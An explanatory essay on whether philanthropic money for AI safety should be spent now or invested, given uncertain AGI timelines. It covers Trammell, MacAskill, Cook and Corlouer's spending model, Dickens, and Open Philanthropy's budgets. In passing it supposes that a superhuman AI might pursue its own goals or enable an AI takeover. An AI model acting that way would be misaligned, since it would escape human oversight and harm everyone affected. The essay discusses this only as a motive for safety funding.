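# Short AI timelines and the case for spending philanthropic money now

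## Why would a donor save, and how do short AI timelines change the answer?

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for years or decades to give more later. Foundations have always held money back, but the modern argument comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who developed it at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Its audience is mostly in effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as they can with each dollar. At least one fund now works this way. According to Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, the fund invests donations and aims to make its large grants when the best opportunities arrive, "which may be years, decades, or even centuries ahead".

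The main objection to saving is that advanced AI may arrive before the money is spent. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some writers instead discuss transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Donors who worry about either want to fund work that makes it go well, such as research on keeping AI systems under control. If the technology arrives in five years, a fund that planned to start granting in fifty will be too late to support that work. Whether to save therefore depends a good deal on a donor's AI timelines, the probabilities the donor assigns to different arrival dates for AGI or transformative AI.

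### What a patient donor gains by waiting

A $1,000 gift invested at 5% a year after inflation grows to about $131,500 in a century. Trammell starts from this kind of growth in a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*.

Investment growth alone doesn't show that a donor should save, because the cost of doing good also rises as poor people get richer and other donors fund the cheapest fixes first. Trammell claims that investments will nearly always grow faster than that cost because people are impatient. Most people prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure later, and care more about themselves than about their descendants, so they demand extra payment for waiting. Suppose investments return 6% a year, while the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises 4% a year. The two-point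 difference is the extra payment for waiting, and a donor who isn't impatient can earn it by saving. Over a century, the donor's money would grow 339-fold, but because costs would also rise, it would do nearly seven times as much good.

For example, Trammell says a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as buying it outright, so a buyer willing to wait until the lease ends to own the land pays about a tenth of the full price.

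Donors who wait can also use what other people learn in the meantime. Nobody two hundred years ago could have known to hand out anti-malarial bed nets. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, suspects this matters more than investment returns. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* he notes that thirty years at 5% multiplies a donation by only 4.3. Saving a life costs about $7 million through US government spending and an estimated $3,500 through bed nets, so learning about bed nets could let a donor save about two thousand times as many lives with the same money.

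The same essay describes a strategy MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". Suppose the best charity available today does 1 unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a charity twice as good appears, and if none does, the best option gets 20% worse. After seven years, the donor has a 52% chance of having found the better charity. That chance is worth 1.04 units per dollar, slightly more than giving at once, even if the money earns nothing.

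States sometimes seize long-lived funds, and trustees sometimes drift from the founder's purpose. Trammell accounts for both risks by subtracting a yearly amount from the fund's return. His most telling example is the waqf, a charitable trust under Islamic law. As he remembers the figures, waqfs grew to hold a percentage in the teens or twenties of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman empire, before expropriation and the First World War put an end to them.

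The argument for saving applies most clearly to gifts to the poor, where economists can at least estimate how costs change over time. For reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how costs change. AI timelines matter most for this second kind of giving.

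### Is our own time unusually influential?

Waiting for a better moment to give makes sense only if one lies ahead. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it might not, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", a few dangerous centuries that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made this idea useful to donors by defining the influentialness of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all later history, but had no way of finding that out, did not live at an influential time in this sense.

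AI is one of the main reasons to think that we live at an unusually influential time. On a view MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, the first AI that far exceeds human ability may permanently settle civilisation's values, by pursuing either its own goals or those of whoever controls it. If so, the years just before it would be the most influential there will ever be.

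MacAskill doubted this, partly because of the base rate. In a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he reckoned that civilisation might have a million centuries to come. Any one century then starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential, or 1 in 100,000 if we consider only the first tenth of history. Raising the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about 3, and the arguments about AI were informal. He also called the conclusion "fishy", like a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. The pack probably wasn't shuffled, and the reasoning about our own importance has probably gone wrong somewhere.

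He also argued from history. An educated European of 1600 believed in werewolves and took slavery for granted, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2400 may think the same of us.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found ambiguities in the definition. Trammell, who shared much of MacAskill's doubt, pointed out that spending now can make sense even if this isn't the most important century ever. Theft and value drift limit how long money can be saved, so this century only needs to be the most important of the next ten or so.

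But Trammell also saw that a few centuries is a long time for investments to grow. If influence stays high for 400 years, a donor should still invest now and spend around year 350. Spending a lot of money today makes sense only if influence will peak within about the next ten years.

Short AI timelines imply such a peak. In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines." He had come to take seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years. He took even more seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.

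Part of his reason was track record. He had informally compared people who extrapolate broad historical trends with people who reason from the mechanics of a particular case, and thought the second group had done better on COVID, solar power and AI progress. His other reason was investment. AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress.

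The investment argument seems the better of the two because it addresses the base-rate worry directly, by giving a measurable way in which this decade differs from the others. The track record offers less support. MacAskill said he wished he had kept score more formally. He also said that superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting contests, did not share many of his views.

### The objection, premise by premise

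The case for spending before AGI rests on three premises, and each could fail separately.

- AGI may come soon. If this is false, investments have decades to grow before the period that matters, and Trammell's ordinary case for saving stands more or less untouched.
- Money does far more good before AGI than after it. If this is false, AGI is no deadline, and a donor still holding money when it arrives has lost little. Some defenders of saving now argue just that.
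- Useful work takes time. If this is false, a donor can keep investing until AGI is visibly close and then spend everything at once. That plan also needs a clear warning.

Trammell accepted the objection for people who expect transformative AI within about a decade, agreeing that they have an "important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. For longer timelines, he found the answer ambiguous because an even more pivotal opportunity might come later.

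Trammell was less sympathetic to Wiblin's point that some work has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't put up the top floor at the same time as the first. He replied that most of this is just diminishing returns, since each further dollar spent in the same year achieves less than the one before, which is already a reason to spread spending out. That seems right for a donor planning over centuries, but it is less comforting if AGI is perhaps five years away, because a research field that takes four years to train its people has to start almost at once.

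### A toy comparison

The following sum is an illustration and makes no attempt at a real estimate. Let r be the yearly return on investments, h the chance that AGI arrives this year, and k the fraction of its value that unspent money keeps afterwards. A dollar given today does one dollar's worth of good. A dollar invested for a year grows to 1 + r, and keeps its full worth if AGI has not arrived (probability 1 − h) but only the fraction k if it has (probability h). Waiting a year wins only if

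(1 + r)(1 − h + hk) > 1

| Return (r) | Chance of AGI this year (h) | Value kept after AGI (k) | Worth of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 0 | 1.017 | Save |
| 7% | 10% | 0 | 0.963 | Spend |
| 7% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.017 | Save |
| 2% | 5% | 0 | 0.969 | Spend |

If saved money earns 7% a year and becomes worthless after AGI, spending now beats saving once the annual chance of AGI, h, exceeds about 6.5%. At a constant 6.5% a year, the cumulative chance of AGI would reach 50% in about ten years, which is close to Trammell's threshold. If unspent money instead kept half its value after AGI, h would have to exceed about 13%.

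The last row sets r to the two-point gap between returns and growth in the cost of doing good, which is arguably the fairer figure. The break-even annual chance of AGI then falls to roughly 2%, or even odds within 35 years, so timelines don't have to be very short to favour spending.

The chance of AGI also weakens the case for "watch then pounce", in which a donor saves until a better charity appears. If each year brings a 10% chance of an AGI that makes money worthless, the better charity is about as likely to appear after AGI as before it. A donor who waits indefinitely for a charity twice as good as today's therefore has about a half chance of using it, so waiting is worth no more than giving today.

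The toy model ignores diminishing returns, so it always implies spending everything or nothing, whereas a real funder would spread its grants over several years. (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer have built a model that includes diminishing returns.) The toy model also values a dollar spent just before AGI as highly as one spent five years earlier, and it treats r as independent of h. Trammell observed that if everyone expected a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, investors would demand a return about one percentage point higher. So if investors expect AGI, market returns might already compensate savers for some of the risk.

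Cook has said that his view depends mainly on AI timelines. He thinks donors in effective altruism should spend faster than they do, but if he believed AGI would probably not arrive this century, he would almost certainly want them to spend less now.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher in effective altruism, has pointed out that donors who think the critical period is far off should not automatically save. Spending can build capacity for later by training researchers or persuading others to carry on the work. In his chapter, MacAskill counts recruiting like-minded people as a form of investment, alongside stocks and bonds. Which form works better depends on messy facts about the grants available, and Cotton-Barratt guessed that people on both sides of the timing question should lean towards spending.

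### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Expert opinion on AI timelines has changed direction within the past year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that he recorded a video early in the year explaining why so many experts' timelines had lengthened, but that they had shortened again before he published it.

In the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It is not AGI, because it covers only programming. The group's summer follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), reports slightly shorter timelines again. Wiblin found the year's evidence less decisive than it first looked,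 because in August models still struggled with complex real-world tasks such as running a shop.

Forecasts this far apart give opposite answers in the toy comparison. An even chance of AGI by 2032 implies about an 11% chance each year, well above the 6.5% break-even, which favours spending. An even chance by 2050 implies less than 3% a year, which favours saving at a 7% return. A donor unsure which forecast to believe could average them, or could give the early dates extra weight, as a commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends. The commenter argues that fewer people are working on the problem now and that plans for the near future have less time to become outdated. If that is right, a dollar does more good if AGI comes early, and a donor can have reason to spend now even if they think a later date is more likely.

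## How fast should AI safety money be spent when the arrival date is uncertain?

The toy comparison can't help a funder with $4 billion for AI safety decide how much to spend each year, because it only ever recommends spending everything or nothing. Cook and Corlouer's model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) gives a figure for every year. They tentatively concluded that funders concerned with AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that these funders were spending at most 3%.

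### From dollars to a chance of success

The model has a single funder, who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends x on research and y on influence, and invests the rest of its capital, M. Research spending builds up a stock, R, of technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence spending builds up I, the funder's degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through law. With Cook's best guesses filled in, and money in millions of dollars, the yearly changes are:

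- Change in M = rM − x − y
- Change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Capital starts at $4 billion. Its growth rate, r, starts at 20% a year, roughly the pace at which effective altruism's money had grown since 2015. Over about ten years, r falls to 8.5%, the historical return on shares in large American companies. Spending has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's new research, and doubling influence spending adds only 15% to new influence.

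Both stocks also decay. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change, and influence has a half-life of 2.8 years because the companies a funder has built ties with may fall behind. Competition also makes influence more expensive. The factor c fell from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022, and eventually falls to 0.02, when a given sum buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015. But the I^0.3 term makes it easier for a funder with a good reputation to gain more influence.

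Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This formula makes them partial substitutes. Extra research can make up for missing influence, but less and less well as the shortage grows. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the probability that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

(The published version omits the reciprocal, and without it every probability would be greater than one.) S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the probability of success is 50%, and l determines how steeply that probability rises around S₀. A bit more preparation helps a funder most when preparedness is near S₀, and helps little when it is very low or very high.

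The funder then chooses its spending schedule to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the funder's AI timeline, the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. U is therefore the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a discount rate of 2% a year for other catastrophes that might make the work pointless. A success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. On the best schedule, one more dollar adds the same amount to U whether the funder puts it into research, influence or investments.

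### Why short timelines don't mean spending everything at once

Suppose a funder has $400 million for research and expects AGI in about four years. Spending all of it in the first year yields 400^0.3, or about 6.0 units of research. Spending $100 million a year yields about 4.0 units each year. The four-year total is 15.9 units, about 2.6 times as much, before counting any returns on the unspent money. Spending everything in the first year produces more research only if AGI arrives within about eighteen months.

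A funder with short timelines should spend fast, but over several years. The table gives Cook and Corlouer's approximate results for the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over spending a constant 4% a year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and the harder cases have a flatter success curve.

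| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5% (+1.55%) |

The post is inconsistent about the lowest of these rates, which it gives elsewhere as 6.5%. The improvements are relative, so a gain of 39.3% could mean raising the chance of success from 25% to about 35%. The 2030 column is for a funder whose median arrival date was eight years away, which would be about 2034 for a funder in late 2026.

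A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when timelines are short and the slowest when they are long. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat bottom of the curve. With decades left, it can grow its capital until it can afford to reach the steep part, but with eight years it has to start climbing at once. Cook and Corlouer give the same explanation for their finding that a richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital each year.

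These are point estimates, but nobody knows the inputs that precisely. In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo run, which draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible and looks for the spending schedule that does best on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that he had used few samples, but these results still deserve more weight than the table, and they support a much milder recommendation. A constant 4%, the table's baseline, is at the low end of the best range.

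### How much a better forecast is worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by improving its timelines. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to the forecasting site Metaculus's timeline at that time, with a median of 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, a funder gains 35%, judged by its new timeline, if it switches from certainty in the later timeline to certainty in the earlier one and changes its spending schedule to match. (The post's summary says 40%.) Switching the other way gains 20%. If the problem is hard, the largest gains go to a funder who was wrongly confident in short timelines, presumably because it would otherwise have used up its capital at the bottom of the curve.

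A funder gains almost nothing by shifting less than ten percentage points of belief from one timeline to the other, and very little even by going from 40% to 60%. An undecided funder therefore need not revise its budget whenever forecasters move their medians by a year. Cook also thought the community was spending less than even the later timeline justified, so the case for spending somewhat more did not depend on knowing which timeline was right.

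### Waiting for a warning

Some donors might prefer to keep investing until AGI is visibly close. Cook and Corlouer tested a version of this strategy by adding a "fire alarm", a warning after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The funder can spend only part of its money between the alarm and AGI's arrival, because large holdings are slow to sell and the alarm might look false. Spending 10% of its capital in the six months after the alarm raised U by 36% compared with no alarm, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. To their surprise, the alarm also raised the best spending rate for the period before it. They speculated that the alarm works like extra starting capital.

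Trammell then found a mistake in this part of the model. The exponent on research spending is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the unit of money. Measured in millions, $100 million buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it, other things equal. Measured in billions, the same sum buys a little over half as much. Cook pointed out that the main results assume no alarm, but later said that he had not computed corrected figures for the cases with one, so the 36% and 56% figures are best ignored.

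Cook and Corlouer's second model is used to estimate when the AI safety community should stop building capacity and start using it up. The community has a stock of skills, people and trust, which grows at 40% a year at first and eventually at 20%. It can "crunch", turning some of that stock into work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, such as adding safety features to current AI systems. In the model, if the median arrival date is 2030, the community should crunch 5–10% of its capacity each year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should start at 3% a year at most.

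In every case the heaviest crunching comes after the single most likely arrival date. That date is early because the model uses a log-normal timeline, which rises quickly and then has a long tail. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the curve peaks in about 2027. One commenter found the result so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reductio against the model, but crunching hardest after 2027 is quite reasonable for someone who thinks AGI will probably take until 2040. The assumption that a movement can go on growing by 20% a year is weaker, and the case for waiting depends on it.

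### Betting on an early or a late arrival

A funder can also plan for an arrival date it thinks less likely because its money would do more good if AGI arrived then. For example, someone who expects AGI by 2030 might decide that nothing useful can happen by then, and save in case it comes later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, betting on long timelines is only occasionally worthwhile. The chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply with a few decades of preparation, the discount rate has to be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap to buy or not matter much. In their example, the chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives this year, and the discount rate is only 0.5% a year.

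A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend heavily now, while influence is affordable, if research can't substitute for influence and influence either decays fast or is quickly becoming expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this case because the chance to spend early will not last.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes a case for looking somewhat further ahead. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so MacAskill and Taylor separately estimated how good the future would be in each world without a takeover. Taylor's estimate was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. Both thought a very early and sudden arrival would make it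 easier for a few people to seize power. Both also rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more control by then.

On these numbers, someone should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 29–54% more in a 2027 world than in a 2035 world. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this test. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively without time to train people and start organisations. They conclude that funders should concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

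MacAskill and Taylor admit that their estimates could have put 2027 first if they had repeated the exercise on another day. Their point about how quickly a field can absorb money is more robust, and it rests on the same diminishing returns that lead Cook and Corlouer to spread spending out. The two analyses differ in how they value a later success. In Cook and Corlouer's model, with a 2% discount rate, a success in 2035 counts for about 15% less than one in 2027, whereas Forethought counts it for more. Using Forethought's values in that model would shift some money from this year to later ones, though a funder planning for 2035 would still want to begin spending now.

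A commenter on *Broad Timelines* also gives a practical reason to favor spending early. The commenter expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would keep less of its value if AGI arrives early.

### When leftover money still has value

Cook and Corlouer assign no value to money the funder still holds when AGI arrives. This assumption favours spending and may explain part of their result. Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a simpler model that does count leftover money. Once a decade, donors choose how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If AGI arrives before enough research is done, everyone dies. Otherwise, donors benefit in proportion to the logarithm of their remaining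 capital.

If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Shorter timelines still mean faster spending, but at rates far below Cook and Corlouer's 25–35%.

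In an earlier version of his model, Dickens gave leftover money no value and only minimised the risk of extinction. Under the best plan, donors then spent far more of the budget each decade, and under some conditions all of it. One reader preferred that version, arguing that if a friendly AGI secures an enormous future, the donors' remaining money matters very little by comparison. Dickens still chose to value leftover money because doing so was a harder test of the link between timelines and spending, and the link held. His two versions suggest that the direction of the effect is fairly secure and that its size depends heavily on what money can do after AGI. Cook has since said that money will most likely do nothing by then, because he thinks the most likely outcome of AGI is human disempowerment or extinction.

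Dickens also applied the model to workers instead of money. If recruiting and training increase the workforce by 20% a year, and AGI has a median date of 2050, the best plan in the model is for everyone to build capacity until 2050 and only then start direct research. As in Cook and Corlouer's second model, a high enough growth rate can justify a very long wait.

### How far to trust the numbers

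Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Averaging over the uncertain inputs lowered the best spending rate to single figures, though uncertainty in the inputs doesn't in itself favour faster or slower spending.

Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness may be that it has no separate term for safety work that universities or AI companies would do anyway. If outsiders might solve the problem first, work the funder pays for later is more likely to be redundant, which acts like a higher discount rate and favours spending sooner. If outsiders are certain to do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

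The right pace of spending also depends on other donors. Trammell thought the approach was largely right for a donor who controls the whole AI safety budget, although he considered the errors serious enough to make its figures unreliable. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how others will react, because they may spend less when that donor spends more. Cook replied that funders in this field share a goal and can reasonably be treated as a single donor.

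The model also assumes that capital grows smoothly, whereas in practice it arrives irregularly and in large amounts. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, predicts a large but slow influx of money from people who have grown rich from AI. When the post appeared, the AI company Anthropic had not announced a stock-market listing, and its employees would have to wait months after one before they could sell their shares. Money is scarce until this influx comes, so today's donors should spend faster than the model suggests, especially on starting organisations that larger funders can expand later. Cook and Corlouer did some preliminary runs with new donors arriving over time and doubted that this would change their answer much.

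Cook and Corlouer also assume that spending has no effect on when AGI arrives. If influence could delay it, early spending on influence would be worth more, but they think the effect is small when timelines are short. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power, a decision that affects the pace of AI but doesn't involve donors. In that model, the danger builds up over many months, and safety knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that remains. Cook and Corlouer miss this further reason to act early because they judge preparedness only at the moment AGI arrives.

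Several other factors that the model leaves out would favour slower spending. Its default settings assume that AI doesn't help with safety research, but if AI workers make research cheaper, later money will buy more of it. The model also assumes that there are always more projects to fund, with quality falling gradually. One commenter suspected that funders had already paid for everything worth funding, and that a much lower funding bar would do harm by making the movement look wasteful. And if grantmakers can check more applications in future, some spending should wait until then.

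The estimate of starting capital was out of date within weeks. Cook had estimated effective altruism's wealth at $32.3 billion and assigned at least $4 billion of it to AI safety. But $17 billion of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Removing his share cuts the $4 billion to about $1.9 billion. In the model, halving the starting capital lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219 and reduces the best percentage to spend each year. The assumed growth rate also looks too high, since without Bankman-Fried the movement's wealth had grown by only about 6% a year since 2015. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate too, although even at 5% growth that rate stayed above what the community was spending.

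The collapse also made existing spending a larger share of the available money. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. That is 2% of $4 billion but about 4% of $1.9 billion, which is already at the bottom of the range that Cook's Monte Carlo run supports.

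## How has Open Philanthropy decided how fast to spend?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, first used a rule of thumb to decide how fast to spend. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They want to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, so they can save for a few decades but can't let it grow for centuries, as Trammell's patient donor might.

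In 2015 Open Philanthropy capped its yearly giving at 5% of the available capital, for reasons given in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). (GiveWell evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy started as a project within it.) American private foundations have to pay out at least 5% a year, so this was a low rate for a large funder. It also roughly matched the return after inflation that Tuna and Moskovitz could expect, so they could give 5% a year without using up their capital while staff learned how to find good grants. The percentage would rise later.

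Under the cap, the staff recommended a grant if it looked clearly better than giving the same money to some of the poorest people in the world. This was a demanding test for grants within the United States. The average American has about 100 times as much income as those people, so an extra dollar is worth roughly 100 times as much to them as to the average American. A grant that helped Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar.

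The cap turned out not to matter much, because giving stayed below 5% in both 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million of grants in 2015 and over $100 million in 2016.

### What would the last dollar achieve?

Open Philanthropy tries to compare each grant with its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expects to make before its money runs out, because spending a dollar today leaves one dollar less for that grant. In 2015 it assumed the last dollar would go to cash transfers. GiveWell's top charities looked several times better than cash transfers, which favoured giving to them now.

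Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then ran the organisation, changed his mind a year later. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, listed four ways in which Open Philanthropy might later find much better uses for billions of dollars:

- It might decide that the far future matters more than it had assumed.
- It might decide the same about animals.
- An outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might become able to absorb far more money.
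- Something nobody had thought of might turn up.

He imagined that each of the four had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar do five times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A saved dollar would then be worth about 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to those charities (34% × 5), even if it did no good in the other 66% of cases.

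This result would hold at much lower odds, since four chances of about 5.5% each would be enough to break even. It is more sensitive to the assumption that the four possibilities are independent. If they always happened together or not at all, the overall chance would be only 10%, and a saved dollar would be worth half as much as one given to the charities. Karnofsky called his view "very tentative" and unstable.

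Taken alone, the calculation implied giving GiveWell's charities as little as possible, but he recommended $50 million, about the same as at the end of 2015. He thought the most and the least Good Ventures might give them could differ by more than $100 million a year, and he didn't want to swing between the two whenever his opinion changed, because charities and other donors have to plan. He was also uneasy about giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save for speculative projects on AI.

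In 2016, AI was partly a reason to keep money. Karnofsky thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but he had seen few grants worth making. He hoped that funding a small field early would create more of them. He also thought that in several years AI might look imminent and there might be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund. A 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, far below the 6.5% at which the toy comparison starts to favour spending.

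### Why a funder commissioned an AI forecast

By 2018 Open Philanthropy was preparing to give much more each year and had to decide which causes would receive most of the increase. Karnofsky's 10% figure came from discussions with technical advisers, and Ajeya Cotra, a staff researcher, set out to examine it more carefully. In an early 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she called AI timelines "basically the most urgent question" among the empirical questions that could affect the budget.

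Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 12–15%, and her median date was 2055.

The forecast also mattered for when to spend, because Cotra expected the best opportunities for AI grants to come five to ten years before transformative AI. Before that window, there are fewer people to fund and later events may undo what they achieve, while closer to transformative AI the field may have plenty of money from other sources. Her median date implies heavy spending in about 2045–2050. If transformative AI instead arrives in 2032, the best window is 2022 to 2027.

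Cotra also tried to estimate the value of the last dollar spent on longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future, mainly by reducing existential risk. She wanted a dull, reliable equivalent of cash transfers that could absorb billions of dollars. AI safety was too small a field for this, so she chose research and manufacturing that would speed up the response to new diseases. It took several months to a year to develop a vaccine or antiviral and start distributing it, and she thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks.

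Cotra assumes that humanity will develop this ability eventually, and that funding only brings the date forward. Moving the date from 2041 to 2040, for example, would remove a fraction of one year's existential risk from disease. Dividing the cost by that reduction gives about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. Cotra thought this quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

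She meant the estimate to be conservative, because AI work already looked more cost-effective. But a lower bound on cost-effectiveness is of limited help in setting a spending rate. Open Philanthropy could safely reject any longtermist grant that cost more than $200 trillion per world saved, but a grant that beat that figure might still be less cost-effective than the true last dollar. The estimate was more useful for showing that longtermist staff could spend a very large budget on something worthwhile. It didn't change how much they gave in the short run, because they were already finding fewer good grants than they wanted.

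### The pause of 2022 and the bar that followed

Open Philanthropy gave roughly $400 million in 2021 and planned to give twice that in 2022 and three times that by 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* puts the 2022 total at over $650 million and says that a falling stock market forced a change of plan. Moskovitz held a lot of Meta stock, and the assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during the year. Then FTX collapsed, which ended the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking operation. In November 2022 Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI.

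The loss of another funder, the Future Fund, made saved money more valuable. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), Alexander Berger, who succeeded Karnofsky as chief executive, assumes by default that returns are logarithmic, so halving the money in a field doubles the good that one more dollar can do there. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without it, expected funding for work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy now had much better uses for its money than a marginal grant from 2021.

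To set a new funding bar, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sorted the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They compared these costs with the yearly spending that would exhaust their longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

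According to Open Philanthropy's announcement in early 2023, about 40% of the recent grants, measured in dollars, would have cleared the new bar outright. About 70% would have passed if it included a lower tier that staff would fund only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single guess was 55%. Berger later defended having made grants that no longer passed. He argued that if a funder's expected funding halves and its old grants all still look good, the funder wasn't "spending aggressively enough before".

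Karnofsky said that the choice between 20 and 50 years made little difference to yearly spending, and a simple calculation shows why. If capital earns 5% a year after inflation, spending it in equal yearly amounts takes about 5.5% of the starting sum each year over 50 years, or about 8% over 20 years. A ten-year horizon, which might suit someone who expects AGI by then and thinks money will be useless afterwards, takes about 13%. Karnofsky did not tie his horizons to AI timelines. Actual spending could roughly double before it would use up the capital in 20 years.

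He would have preferred to estimate how much each current and future grant reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe, then fund any that did more per dollar than the last dollar spent. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to follow over his informal judgement. Doing it properly would take far more time, which he preferred to spend finding and checking grants. Relying on judgement seems reasonable when the models have dozens of guessed inputs, but it meant that a change in AI timelines had no set effect on the budget.

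### Was the shortage one of money or of staff?

In March 2024 Berger announced a plan to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years while keeping the higher bar. He thought this was possible because the number of grants above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year.

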